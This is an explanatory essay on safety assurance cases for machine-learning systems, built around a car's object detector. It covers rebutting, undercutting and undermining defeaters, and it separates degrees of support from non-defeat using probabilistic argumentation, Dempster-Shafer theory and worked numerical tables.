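# Degrees of support and non-defeat in safety assurance cases for AI systems

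## Assurance cases, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system has some required property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Developers write one before a system goes into service, someone with authority reviews and approves it, and the developers keep it up to date for as long as the system runs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the safety case as the most widely used approach to assuring autonomous systems. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned and compelling argument that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The argument needs these limits because nobody can show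 that a system is safe everywhere and for every use.

A car with a camera makes a convenient example. In the scenario that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes up, the camera feeds an object detector, a machine-learning program that marks the vehicles in each image, and the danger is a stopped car ahead that the detector misses. One miss does no harm, since a second program, the tracker, remembers what the detector has already found. The tracker loses the object after nine misses in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash. An assurance case for such a detector might look like this (the figure of one in 1,000 is only for illustration, and a real road car would need a far stricter one):

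| Part of the case | In the detector's case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | In the conditions the car was designed for, missed detections cause a crash in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a stopped car. |
| Subclaim A | The detector misses a stopped car fourteen times in a row in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. |
| Subclaim B | With fewer than fourteen misses in a row, the car still has time to brake. |
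| Evidence | For A, test results on recorded drives. For B, tests of the tracker and a calculation of braking distances. |
| Assumption | The recordings resemble the roads, weather and light in which the car will drive. |
| Reason linking A and B to the top claim | A crash of this kind needs at least fourteen misses in a row, and such runs are rare enough. |

Each claim is a statement that is either true or false, so "the detector is good" would not qualify. The assumption is something the argument needs but does not prove. Many assumptions in cases for autonomous vehicles come from the operational design domain, the description of the roads and conditions for which the developers built the system. The reasons are the easiest part to overlook because writers often leave them unstated. The step from the test results to subclaim A also relies on a reason, namely that a good score on recordings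 is a reason to expect good performance on the road.

Two notations are commonly used to draw such arguments. Goal Structuring Notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows claims as rectangles and references to evidence as circles. Arrows show support, and other shapes show assumptions and the reasoning between claims. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes the other notation, which has only the three elements in its name. A writer can omit the argument element where the step is obvious.

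The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that diagramming an argument in the notation does not establish that the argument is true. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that the diagram also does not specify how to treat uncertain or conflicting evidence, or how much several supports add up to when they depend on one another, so experts have to judge these for themselves.

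### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Arguments of this kind are defeasible, meaning that a person can accept one and later be right to withdraw the conclusion after learning something new. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or an argument for it. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and engineers adopted the distinction from his field. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, dates it to his own publications of 1970 and 1974, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* also credits him with it.

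A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. Suppose engineers drive the car towards stopped vehicles 200 times, in conditions it was designed for, and in six of those the detector misses the vehicle fourteen times in a row. Six in 200 is thirty times the limit in subclaim A, so the engineers now have a reason to think that the subclaim is false.

An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim without supporting the claim's negation. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, and the observer then learns that red lights are shining on it. The observer loses the original reason for thinking the object is red but gains no reason to think it is another colour, since red objects also look red in red light. The same thing happens to the detector's case if the developers discover that they trained it on the recordings they later used to test it.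 A detector can score well on images from its training and badly on new ones, so the test score now shows very little about how this one will perform on the road. The detector may still be excellent, and nobody has seen it miss a car.

A doubtful assumption can weaken an argument in the same way. If every recording comes from a dry summer day but the car will also drive through the winter, the test does not show whether the car performs well or badly in those conditions.

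Pollock held that rebutting and undercutting defeaters are the only two kinds. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein brought defeaters into assurance cases to explain where confidence comes from, and their *Eliminative Induction* adds a third kind, the undermining defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence. If the argument is that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then "Tweety is a penguin" rebuts the conclusion, "Tweety is a young bird from a species that does fly" undercuts the inference, and "Tweety is really a bat" undermines the premise. The third kind is useful as a checklist item for an assurance case, since a test report may well describe an earlier version of the software. It makes less difference to the logic, because one can also treat "Tweety is really a bat" as a rebutting defeater of the lower claim "Tweety is a bird", and on both treatments the top claim loses support without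 its negation gaining any.

Engineers also use "undercutting" more loosely than Pollock did. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a method of building assurance cases, uses the word whenever the evidence is inadequate for the confidence required. A valid test on only twenty recordings would then count as undercut, even though the only problem with the link is that it is weak.

Finding defeaters is a large part of reviewing a case, just as finding hazards is a large part of designing the system. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out a procedure for recording them. A reviewer attaches a doubt to any element of the diagram, even one as vague as "there's something missing here". Someone then investigates and builds a small, separate argument for or against the doubt. If the doubt proves right, the developers must change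 the case, and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw small enough to accept openly as a residual risk. If the doubt proves wrong, it stays in the file as a comment for later readers with the same concern.

Where a reviewer attaches a defeater matters. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people can easily challenge valid evidence when they actually object to how it has been used. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in practice, defeaters are still ad hoc and inconsistently described, with no documentation standards.

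Herd and Heinemann (2026) observe in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that a defeater in a scheme of this kind either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. That works when the investigation reaches an answer, but investigations often don't reach one. The developers may know that two contractors shared a folder of recordings but be unable to establish what went into training. They then have a defeater that might hold, and they need a way to express that uncertainty.

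### Three meanings of confidence

The usual word for what a case provides is "confidence", and people use it for at least three different things.

One probability in an assurance case is the failure probability stated in the claim. The claim that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters describes the car and the road, and is true or false whether or not anyone has assessed the car. Another is the degree of belief that the claim is true. An assessor who is 90 percent sure of the one-in-1,000 claim is describing their own knowledge. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* that assessors had long neglected the degree of belief and worked only with the failure probability.

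The two numbers are distinct, but a risk estimate needs both, and the same paper shows how much the degree of belief can matter. Industrial standards sort safety functions into safety integrity levels; level 2 covers failure probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100 per demand. Suppose an assessor thinks the most likely figure is three in 1,000, well within level 2, but is unsure. Because a failure probability cannot fall below zero but can be much higher than expected, this doubt raises the average. Under the paper's model, once the assessor is less than about 67 percent sure that the system is in level 2 or better, the average failure probability lies in the worse band, level 1. Twelve experts also assessed a real case for the paper. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90 percent confident of level 2 or better, but its average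 failure probability was still one in 100, the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

The third meaning is the strength of the evidence behind the belief. If one team's detector has found 19 of 20 stopped cars and another team's has found 1,900 of 2,000, each team would put the chance of finding the next car at roughly 95 percent. If each detector then misses one, the small team's figure drops to about 90 percent and the large team's hardly changes. Herd and colleagues make a related distinction between how far an assessor has committed to belief or disbelief and how precise that commitment is. Precision grows with the number of independent observations.

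Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, weigh a piece of evidence by how much more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A test that every detector passes, good or bad, therefore carries no weight, however many times the engineers run it. An assessor may still believe the claim firmly for other reasons, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat weighing the evidence and deciding the final degree of belief as separate steps.

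Goodenough and colleagues use "confidence" in yet another way, counting doubts instead of assigning a probability. In their worked example, a claim that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous faces six detailed doubts. The evidence removes four, so they write the confidence as "4 out of 6" and insist that this is not a fraction. They focus on the two remaining doubts: that the people who tried the keypad may have been atypical, and that the conditions in which they used it may have been. Readers must judge for themselves how important each doubt is, which is a serious limitation when one doubt could defeat the claim and another is trivial.

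Some engineers distrust any figure here because they think it gives a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby give a historical example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which hid a disagreement and contributed to a strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on calculated risks that left out engineers' serious doubts, never expressed as numbers, about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold.

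### Chance, lack of knowledge and the case for two numbers

Engineers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The uncertainty about the seals was epistemic. So is the uncertainty about whether the test recordings went into training, since the answer is already settled but the developers don't know it. Whether low sun will dazzle the camera just as a stopped car comes into view is a matter of chance. Looking through the training files might settle the question about the recordings, but no investigation will tell the developers where the sun will be relative to some future stopped car. They could reduce that risk only by changing the car, for instance with a better camera, or by restricting where and when it drives.

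The distinction between lack of knowledge and chance is a little less clear for software. A program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur, so in one sense its failures are not random. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to not knowing beforehand which circumstances cause failure and when they will arise. In the detector's case, we lack knowledge of which images it gets wrong, and when the car will meet such a scene is largely a matter of chance. A failure rate such as one in 1,000 includes both kinds of uncertainty.

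A single probability can represent either kind of uncertainty, but any probability an assessor does not give to a claim goes to its negation, which is awkward when knowledge is missing. An assessor who is 60 percent sure that the detector meets its limit must be 40 percent sure that it does not, and the figure alone does not show whether the 40 percent comes from observed failures or from tests that may be worthless.

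The assurance cases for two detectors may both give the claim little support, but for different reasons. The developers of one detector have found that their test recordings were also used in training, so they need a fresh test. The other detector has repeatedly missed stopped cars on the track, so its developers need a better detector. A regulator would want to know which situation it faced.

A claim is therefore given two numbers. The degree of support measures how far the evidence, together with the assumptions that hold, establishes the claim. The degree of non-defeat measures how far they fall short of establishing its negation. The claim about the detector with the spoiled test has low support and high non-defeat, while the claim about the detector with the observed misses is low on both. The difference between the two numbers is uncommitted belief, which the evidence has assigned to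 neither the claim nor its negation. High non-defeat alone is not a reason to accept a claim, because a claim that nobody has investigated also has it.

Ordinary probability can express much of this by giving a range of possible failure rates and the likelihood of each. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge this, but they prefer to record belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately because the uncertainty then stays visible at every claim in the argument, and fixed rules exist for combining it. Bloomfield and Rushby think a single probability for each claim is enough, but engineers must first resolve every defeater or accept it as a residual risk that they have shown to be negligible. This condition is demanding, and a team that cannot find out what happened to its recordings has not met it.

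## A test result that depends on a design assumption

Suppose the developers of the car's object detector run it on recorded drives and it passes. They want to conclude that subclaim A is true, so that runs of fourteen misses are rare enough on the road. Call this claim C. The pass establishes C if two assumptions hold. One is that the test is sound, which covers anything that could be wrong with the test itself, such as too few recordings, badly marked vehicles or an old version of the software. The other is that the car operates in the conditions for which the developers designed it. The developers put the probability of a sound test at 0.9 and the probability of matching conditions at 0.8, and they see no connection between the two. (The figures for the detector are invented.)

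Probabilistic argumentation turns such figures into a degree of support and a degree of non-defeat. The assessor assigns probabilities to the assumptions but not to the claim, and uses logic to connect the two. Kohlas and Monney's *Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning* (1993) works out the mathematics for independent assumptions with known probabilities. *Probabilistic Argumentation* (Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, 2011) cites a chapter by Haenni, Kohlas and Lehmann (2000) and an article by Haenni (2009) among the main sources of the theory.

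### Adding up the combinations

Each of the two assumptions can be true or false, which gives four combinations. The assessor works out what would follow from the evidence under each combination.

| Test sound? | Conditions match? | Probability | What the pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | C |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Neither C nor its negation |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Neither |
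| No | No | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Neither |

The degree of support for C is the total probability of the combinations that establish it, which is 0.72. No combination establishes not-C, so not-C has no support and C's degree of non-defeat is 1. The remaining 0.28 is uncommitted belief.

The supports for C and not-C add up to 0.72, although one of the two statements must be true. They don't have to add up to 1 because support is the probability that a claim follows from the evidence, not the probability that it is true, as Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008) explain in *Possible Semantics for a Common Framework of Probabilistic Logics*. C follows with probability 0.72 and fails to follow with probability 0.28, but when C fails to follow, not-C doesn't necessarily follow either. Smets, in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, compares a closely related theory with work on the "probability of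 provability", which is a good short description of what the 0.72 measures.

Non-defeat has the opposite problem, since the values for C and not-C add up to more than 1. The support for C is 0.72, so not-C has a non-defeat of 0.28. C has a non-defeat of 1, which brings the total to 1.28.

The multiplication in the table assumes that the two doubts are independent. *Probabilistic Argumentation and Information Algebras of Probability Potentials* (2018) also assumes independence when it combines two sets of assumptions, and offers a model of when this is justified. Independence is questionable for the detector, because a team that misunderstands winter driving may both record the wrong test drives and describe the wrong design conditions. If the two doubts tend to go together, 0.72 is wrong, but the rest of the method still works because an assessor can use any joint probabilities for the four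 combinations.

### A field report against the claim

Now suppose a test driver reports that the detector lost stopped cars on the road so often that C must be false if the report is accurate. The developers suspect that the driver misread the logs. They give the report a 0.3 probability of being accurate, independent of the other two assumptions. The three assumptions can be true or false in eight combinations, but only four cases matter.

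| | Report accurate (0.3) | Report not accurate (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both test assumptions hold (0.72) | Contradiction: 0.216 | C: 0.504 |
| At least one fails (0.28) | Not-C: 0.084 | Neither: 0.196 |

If everything in the top left cell held, C would be both true and false. This is impossible, so the assessor discards that cell and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 1 − 0.216 = 0.784, so that they add up to one. C then has a support of 0.504 / 0.784 = 0.643 and not-C has a support of 0.084 / 0.784 = 0.107. The non-defeat of C is 1 − 0.107 = 0.893, and the uncommitted belief is 0.25.

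This gives the general definitions. Write P for the probability of a set of combinations:

support(C) = [P(combinations that establish C) − P(contradictory combinations)] / [1 − P(contradictory combinations)]

non-defeat(C) = 1 − support(not-C)

In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the contradictory cell counts among the combinations that establish C (0.72 in total) and among those that establish not-C (0.3 in total). It must therefore be subtracted from both totals.

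Discarding the contradiction also changes how much the developers should trust their assumptions. The probability that the test is sound falls from 0.9 to 0.872, the probability that conditions match falls from 0.8 to 0.745, and the probability that the driver's report is accurate falls from 0.3 to 0.107. The last falls most because the report conflicts with two assumptions that were more probable. The developers should not keep using 0.8 for the design conditions elsewhere in the assurance case, because the driver's report has lowered that probability.

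The step is an ordinary Bayesian update on the fact that the actual combination is consistent. Straßer and Michajlova (2023), in *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty*, apply it to two witnesses. The first, who tells the truth in two cases out of three, says that p and q are both true. The second, who tells the truth in three cases out of four, says that p is true and q is false. They can't both be right, but before the update that combination has a probability of 1/2. Ruling it out leaves a probability of 1/3 that only the first witness is right, 1/2 that only the second is, and 1/6 that neither is. Both witnesses assert p, so its support is 5/6 despite their disagreement about q.

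An assessor who sees half of the probability discarded as contradictory might reasonably question whether the reliabilities were right, but the renormalised figures do not show how much was discarded. In extreme cases, the best known being Zadeh's example, the result can be very misleading. It is sensible to record the discarded probability, which is 0.216 for the detector, next to the two measures.

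### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory reaches the same numbers from a different starting point. Arthur Dempster introduced its central construction in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in 1976. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* describes the move from Bayesian probability as shifting attention from whether a hypothesis is true to what the evidence means. Shafer's calculus divides a total of 1 among sets of hypotheses, whereas ordinary probability divides it among single hypotheses. A set's share is called its mass.

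When the only options are C and not-C, mass can go to three sets: {C}, {not-C} and {C, not-C}. Mass on {C, not-C} is mass that the evidence does not divide between the two options. Belief in C is the mass on {C}. Plausibility of C is the mass on {C} plus the mass on {C, not-C}, which equals one minus the belief in not-C.

Belief and plausibility match the degrees of support and non-defeat in probabilistic argumentation. Each consistent combination of assumptions leaves a set of answers open, and one can add the combination's probability to the mass of that set. A combination that establishes C leaves only {C}, so belief in C is the total probability of the combinations that establish C, which is its degree of support. Plausibility of C is one minus belief in not-C, and non-defeat of C is one minus the degree of support for not-C, so these are equal too.

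The passed test thus gives a mass of 0.72 to {C} and 0.28 to {C, not-C}. The field report gives 0.3 to {not-C} and 0.7 to {C, not-C}. Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their masses and assigning each product to the answers the two sets share. {C} and {not-C} share none, so their product, 0.216, goes to the empty set. The rule removes it and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The belief in C is 0.643 and the plausibility 0.893, as before.

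Smets describes the theory of hints, published by Kohlas and Monney in 1995, as an interpretation of this theory that is very close to how an engineer thinks. A piece of information can be read in several ways, and exactly one reading is correct, depending on unknown circumstances. The support for a hypothesis is the total probability of the readings that support it. One possible reading of the detector's pass is that the test is sound but the car will meet snow.

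Some followers of Shafer treat belief as a separate quantity that need not come from any probability, whereas in probabilistic argumentation a degree of support is always the probability of something. Defining support as a probability is an advantage in an assurance case because a reviewer who disagrees with the 0.72 can ask what the 0.9 and the 0.8 are probabilities of and argue about those.

### What an ordinary probability would need

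An assessor who wants a single probability for C must add one more number, the probability q that C is true when the argument fails. For the passed test without the field report:

P(C) = 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × q

If detectors of this kind are almost never good enough in untested conditions, q is near 0 and P(C) is about 0.72. If q is one half, P(C) is 0.86, and if nearly every such detector is good enough, P(C) approaches 1. Support is the lowest value that P(C) can take, and non-defeat is the highest. After the field report, q refers to the cases that neither the test nor the report settles, and P(C) is 0.643 + 0.25 × q, which lies between 0.643 and 0.893.

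So the two-number method leaves out information that the single probability contains. Whether this is a strength depends on where q would come from. If the company has put twenty similar detectors on the road and knows how they performed in unfamiliar weather, ignoring that record would waste useful evidence. If q is a guess, P(C) = 0.86 looks more precise than the developers' knowledge justifies. They may still need the guess, because weighing the expected harm of a crash against the cost of a delay requires a probability or a range of probabilities.

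Haenni and colleagues show how much depends on what one assumes about a source that fails. They distinguish an incompetent source, whose report is uninformative when the source is unreliable, from a dishonest one, which then states the opposite of the truth. The calculations so far treat the test as an incompetent source. If the test were a dishonest source, every combination in which an assumption failed would establish not-C, and support and non-defeat would both be 0.72. An assessor who assigns ordinary probabilities of 0.72 to C and 0.28 to not-C is in effect using this second model, though it's hard to think of a reason why a badly run test should be reliably wrong.

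At one extreme of the theory, none of the statements has a probability, so the calculation reduces to plain logic and a claim either follows or doesn't. At the other, all of them have one, including C, and support and non-defeat both equal the ordinary probability of C given the evidence. The two numbers differ because no one has supplied a probability for C.

The 0.9 has to be the probability that the test is sound given that the detector passed, which may differ from the developers' estimate before they saw the result. Suppose they began with 0.9, that a sound test passes 70 percent of detectors, and that an unsound test passes all of them because it is too easy. A pass should then lower the 0.9 to 0.63 / 0.73 = 0.863, and the support for C to 0.69. Neither probabilistic argumentation nor Dempster-Shafer theory makes this correction unless the assessor includes it.

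### Leaked test data

This example considers the passed test without the field report. The developers now learn that two contractors shared a folder, and they think there is a 0.25 probability that some of the test recordings were used in training, which would be an undercutting defeater.

The pass now establishes C only if the test is sound in every other respect, the conditions match, and there was no leak. If the leak is independent of the other two conditions, the support for C is 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54. A leak does not establish that the detector is bad, so not-C still has no support and the non-defeat of C is still 1.

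The argument from the test also has a non-defeat, which is the probability that it is not defeated. The leak is the only defeater on the list, so this probability is 0.75. It is a different quantity from the non-defeat of the claim. The next table gives both for each version of the example, and adds a version in which the developers face both the field report and the possible leak.

| Evidence and doubts | Support for C | Support for not-C | Non-defeat of C | Non-defeat of the test argument |
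|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed test | 0.72 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed test, field report | 0.643 | 0.107 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Passed test, possible leak | 0.54 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Passed test, field report, possible leak | 0.451 | 0.165 | 0.835 | 0.626 |

In the second row the two kinds of non-defeat are equal because the only defeater, the field report, rebuts the claim and so counts against both. An assessor who had seen only examples like this could easily mistake the two for one quantity. The third row shows why that would be harmful. Entering 0.75 as the non-defeat of C would imply that not-C has a support of 0.25, and a reader would conclude that somebody had evidence that the detector is dangerous, when the only finding is a shared folder. The opposite mistake is just as bad, because a manager who sees that the claim has a non-defeat of 1 might think that nobody has raised a serious doubt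 about the test.

The argument's non-defeat is also less well defined than the claim's, because it depends on what the analyst lists as a defeater. Here the analyst assumes that the test is sound and that the conditions match, but could instead list "the test is unsound" and "the conditions do not match" as defeaters, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The argument's non-defeat would then be 0.54. The support for C would be 0.54 either way.

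In the last row, adding the leak to the field report lowers the non-defeat of C from 0.893 to 0.835, even though a leak is not evidence against C. This happens because the passed test had been offsetting the field report. The leak weakens the test, so there is less contradiction to discard (0.162 instead of 0.216) and the report counts more heavily against C. An undercutting defeater leaves a claim's non-defeat unchanged when no other evidence opposes the claim, but can change it when other evidence does.

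"Non-defeat" is not a standard term for either quantity. Here, the non-defeat of a claim means its degree of possibility, the term used by Haenni and colleagues and by Straßer and Michajlova. In Dempster-Shafer theory, it is called plausibility. The nearest familiar usage is from Pollock, who calls arguments "undefeated", and this may be one reason why people shift from discussing the claim to discussing the argument.

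### Measures of an argument's strength

People sometimes need to rank arguments, and two numbers do not always give a ranking. Straßer and Michajlova build on Haenni's system and propose several ways of combining the two into one. They define an argument as a set of assumptions and a conclusion that follows from it. Its degree of support is the lowest probability that its assumptions hold, over all the probability distributions that fit what is known. Its degree of possibility is the highest probability that its conclusion remains possible. In both cases they first discard the contradictory combinations.

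Their degree of support applies to a single argument, while Haenni's applies to a claim and is based on every argument for it. In one of their examples, a conference will allow online attendance if either of two committee members, Peter and Mary, votes for it. Peter will do so with probability 2/3, and Mary with a probability of at least 2/3. The arguments from Peter's vote and from Mary's each have a support of 2/3, but the argument that at least one of them will vote for it has a support of 8/9. For the detector, there is only one argument for C, so the two kinds of support are equal.

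The table gives their measures, with s for support and p for possibility, and applies them to the detector.

| Measure | Definition | Passed test | With field report | With possible leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | s | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.540 |
| Possibility | p | 1 | 0.893 | 1 |
| Mean | (s + p) / 2 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Boosted support | s + (p − s) / m, with m at least 1 (here m = 3) | 0.813 | 0.726 | 0.693 |
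| Convex combination | αs + (1 − α)p, with α from 0 to 1 (here α = 2/3) | 0.813 | 0.726 | 0.693 |
| Precision mean | Mean × (1 − (p − s)) | 0.619 | 0.576 | 0.416 |

Boosted support and the convex combination are the same measure written with different parameters, related by α = 1 − 1/m. The parameter sets how much of the uncommitted belief counts in the argument's favour, and its value can change which argument ranks higher. The argument with the possible leak is very slightly stronger than the argument with the field report by the mean, but weaker by boosted support with m = 3.

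The precision mean penalises a wide gap between an argument's support and its possibility. Straßer and Michajlova think this penalty is wrong in a measure of argument strength, and they illustrate the problem with two conferences. Both will be held partly online if there is a wave of COVID in the autumn, which has a probability of 0.7. Without a wave, the first conference might still go partly online, but the second certainly won't. The argument that the first will go partly online therefore has a support of 0.7 and a possibility of 1, while the argument for the second has 0.7 for both. The first argument should be at least as strong as the second, because its conclusion is at least as probable, but its precision mean is 0.595 and the second's is 0.7.

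Forty-two students in three university philosophy seminars answered a questionnaire to test which measure comes closest to people's judgement. They rated the strength of arguments about an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were yellow or black in unknown proportion, a medical investigation with the same structure, and a variant of that investigation with less precise probabilities. Over all the questions, the plain mean of support and possibility fitted well, with a best value for m of about 2.05 (the mean corresponds to m = 2). The fit was worse for particular kinds of argument. The students were more cautious about arguments with a lot in their favour than about arguments with little. When support was 1/3 and possibility 1, they gave an average strength of 0.58, below the mean of 0.67. When support was 0 and possibility 1/3, they gave 0.29, well above the mean of 0.17.

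The students also rated some arguments differently when only the story changed. One argument with a precise probability scored 0.45 for the urn and 0.32 for the medical case, while the ratings of imprecise arguments barely changed. The researchers call this surprising and have no explanation. They describe the study as small and preliminary, they did not vary the order of the questions, and they had to convert a scale from "very weak" to "very strong" into numbers. The study is some evidence of how people judge arguments, but not of how a regulator should judge them. A regulator has good reason not to use the mean, because it is 0.5 for a claim that nobody has examined.

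Straßer and Michajlova also use strength to decide which arguments defeat which. In their system, an argument must be at least as strong as another to defeat it. It rebuts the other if its conclusion contradicts the other's conclusion, and undercuts it if its conclusion contradicts some of the other's assumptions. The leak has a probability of only 0.25, so although it has already lowered the test argument's support, it would not undercut the argument on any of their measures.

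One might instead accept every claim whose argument is stronger than some threshold. They show that the accepted claims can then contradict each other, even when every probability is precise. In their example, "p1", "p2" and "p1 and p2 are not both true" all score above 0.54. They fix this by adding arguments solely to block such combinations. An assurance case that accepts each subclaim at 0.9 and then treats them all as true runs a similar risk.

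### Pollock's weakest link and Verheij's reply

Everything so far multiplies probabilities, and Pollock thought that this was a mistake. On his weakest-link principle, an argument is as strong as the weakest of its premises and reasons. If one puts the detector's figures into this rule, the argument for C has a strength of 0.8, the lower of 0.9 and 0.8, and not 0.72. (Pollock's own scale of strength runs from zero to infinity, so the comparison is a loose one.)

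Pollock's main argument concerns long lists of premises. If a hundred independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.37, so on the probabilistic view nobody could be justified in relying on all of them at once. Yet Pollock points out that an engineer designing a bridge will readily calculate the size of a girder from a hundred independent measurements. He extends the objection to Dempster-Shafer theory, and it applies equally to the degree of support.

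The bridge example is less convincing than it seems, because the engineer does not need all hundred measurements to be exactly right. Small errors tend to cancel, and engineers choose girders stronger than the calculation requires. If the bridge would collapse whenever any one of the hundred was wrong, 0.37 would be the right figure and nobody should build it. The weakest-link rule also ignores how many things can go wrong, which is a defect in a safety argument. If five independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five are true is 0.33, but by Pollock's rule an argument that needs all five is as strong as an argument that needs only one.

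In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij replies to Pollock using standard probability. He defines the strength of a reason as the conditional probability of its conclusion given its premises. He accepts that a person can have good reasons for each of two conclusions but no good reason for both together, which Pollock found intolerable. If one witness names one suspect and a second witness names another, there is some reason to suspect each of them, but not to think that both did it. Verheij also argues against the weakest-link rule with an example in which evidence supports a statement with strength 0.7 and its negation with strength 0.3. The rule would give the statement and its negation together a strength of 0.3, but their joint probability is 0 because they contradict each other.

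Verheij's general point holds, though this example is not quite fair to Pollock, who applies the rule to an argument in the absence of other relevant arguments and would not count a probability of 0.3 as a reason for anything. In probability theory, the probability that all the premises are true can be no higher than the lowest of their individual probabilities. Pollock treats this upper limit as the actual value, according to Verheij to keep the computation quick. For the detector, the limit is 0.8, and the argument would reach it only if the test was sound whenever the conditions matched.

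They also disagree about whether a second argument for the same conclusion adds support. Pollock doubts that separate reasons for a belief add up, and gives the conclusion the strength of the stronger reason. His example is a community whose members confirm each other's statements only when they are lying, so a second witness makes the story less credible. This is a fair concern about two tests from the same contractor. But it is a reason to find out how the sources are related, and probability can represent any such relationship.

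Pollock changed his mind about weak defeaters. In 1995 he held that a defeater either defeats an argument or leaves it untouched. By 2001 he thought that a weaker argument against a conclusion reduces its justification by subtraction. If the argument for the conclusion has strength x and the argument against it has strength y, the remaining justification is x − y, or zero if y is at least as large as x. He based this change on lottery examples. Suppose one ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If there are nine other tickets, each far more likely to win, it seems safe to conclude that this ticket will lose. If there are thousands of other tickets, each only somewhat more likely to win than this one, Pollock finds the same conclusion less well justified. Under standard probability, the conclusion has a probability of 0.999999 in both cases. That seems the better answer for a safety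 claim, since the danger from a rare fault does not depend on how rare the other faults are.

Verheij also accounts for such weak doubts. He calls any circumstance that lowers the strength of a reason a diminisher, and he keeps the word "defeater" for circumstances that make it impossible for the premises and the conclusion to be true together. As he acknowledges, every such defeater of a reason whose premises remain possible is both undercutting and rebutting, so Pollock's distinction disappears. The leaked recordings would be a diminisher rather than a defeater, because a detector that trained on its own test may still be a good one. A doubtful field report would also be a diminisher. An assessor who works with ordinary probability can still distinguish the leak from the field report by comparing the probability of C after each one with its probability before the test. Proof of a leak would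 bring the probability back to about its pre-test level, and a credible field report could push it below.

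## A claim with no evidence for or against it

Suppose the company builds a new version of its object detector and nobody has tested it. Claim C is still that runs of fourteen misses are rare enough on the road. No combination of assumptions establishes C, and none establishes not-C, so each has a degree of support of 0. Non-defeat is one minus the degree of support for the negation, so each has a non-defeat of 1. "C or not-C" is true whatever the detector is like, so its degree of support is 1.

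Two statements that exclude each other thus each have a support of 0, while the statement that one of them is true has a support of 1. This looks paradoxical only if one reads support as the probability of truth. In *Respecting evidence*, a philosophical defence of belief functions, Smith (2022) compares evidence with proof, noting that lacking a proof of a statement is not the same as having a proof of its negation.

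The same pattern can appear when there is some evidence. Suppose a damaged log shows that two thirds of an older detector's misses happened in rain or low sun, but not which of the two. For a miss picked at random from the log, "it happened in rain or low sun" has support 2/3, while "it happened in rain" and "it happened in low sun" each have support 0.

### No evidence and balanced evidence

An assessor who has no evidence about C but must give it a single probability will often choose 0.5. Smith shows that this number doesn't distinguish having no evidence from having good evidence that the odds are even. In Smith's example, Max knows nothing about a coin and gives heads a probability of 0.5. A laboratory then examines the coin and reports that it is fair. Max now has excellent evidence, but his probability is still 0.5. On the two-number scale, heads starts with support 0 and non-defeat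 1, and the laboratory's report moves both to 0.5.

Balanced evidence about a safety claim is usually messier. Suppose one team's test establishes C if sound, another team's test establishes not-C if sound, and each has a 9/11 (about 0.82) probability of being sound. The tests cannot both be sound, so the assessor discards that combination and rescales the probabilities of the other three to sum to 1.

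| | Support for C | Support for not-C | Non-defeat of C | Uncommitted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two conflicting tests | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

A single probability would probably be 0.5 in both rows. But the untested detector needs a test, whereas the developers of the other detector need to find out which of the two tests went wrong. (The discarded combination had a probability of 0.67, which is itself a strong sign that something did.)

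A defender of ordinary probability can reply that 0.5 only summarises a distribution over the coin's possible biases. Max might spread the probability over every possible bias before the laboratory's report, and put all of it on a fair coin afterwards. But an assessor must then use the whole distribution throughout the argument, and choose the initial distribution without any evidence about what it should be.

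### Dividing outcomes and joining claims

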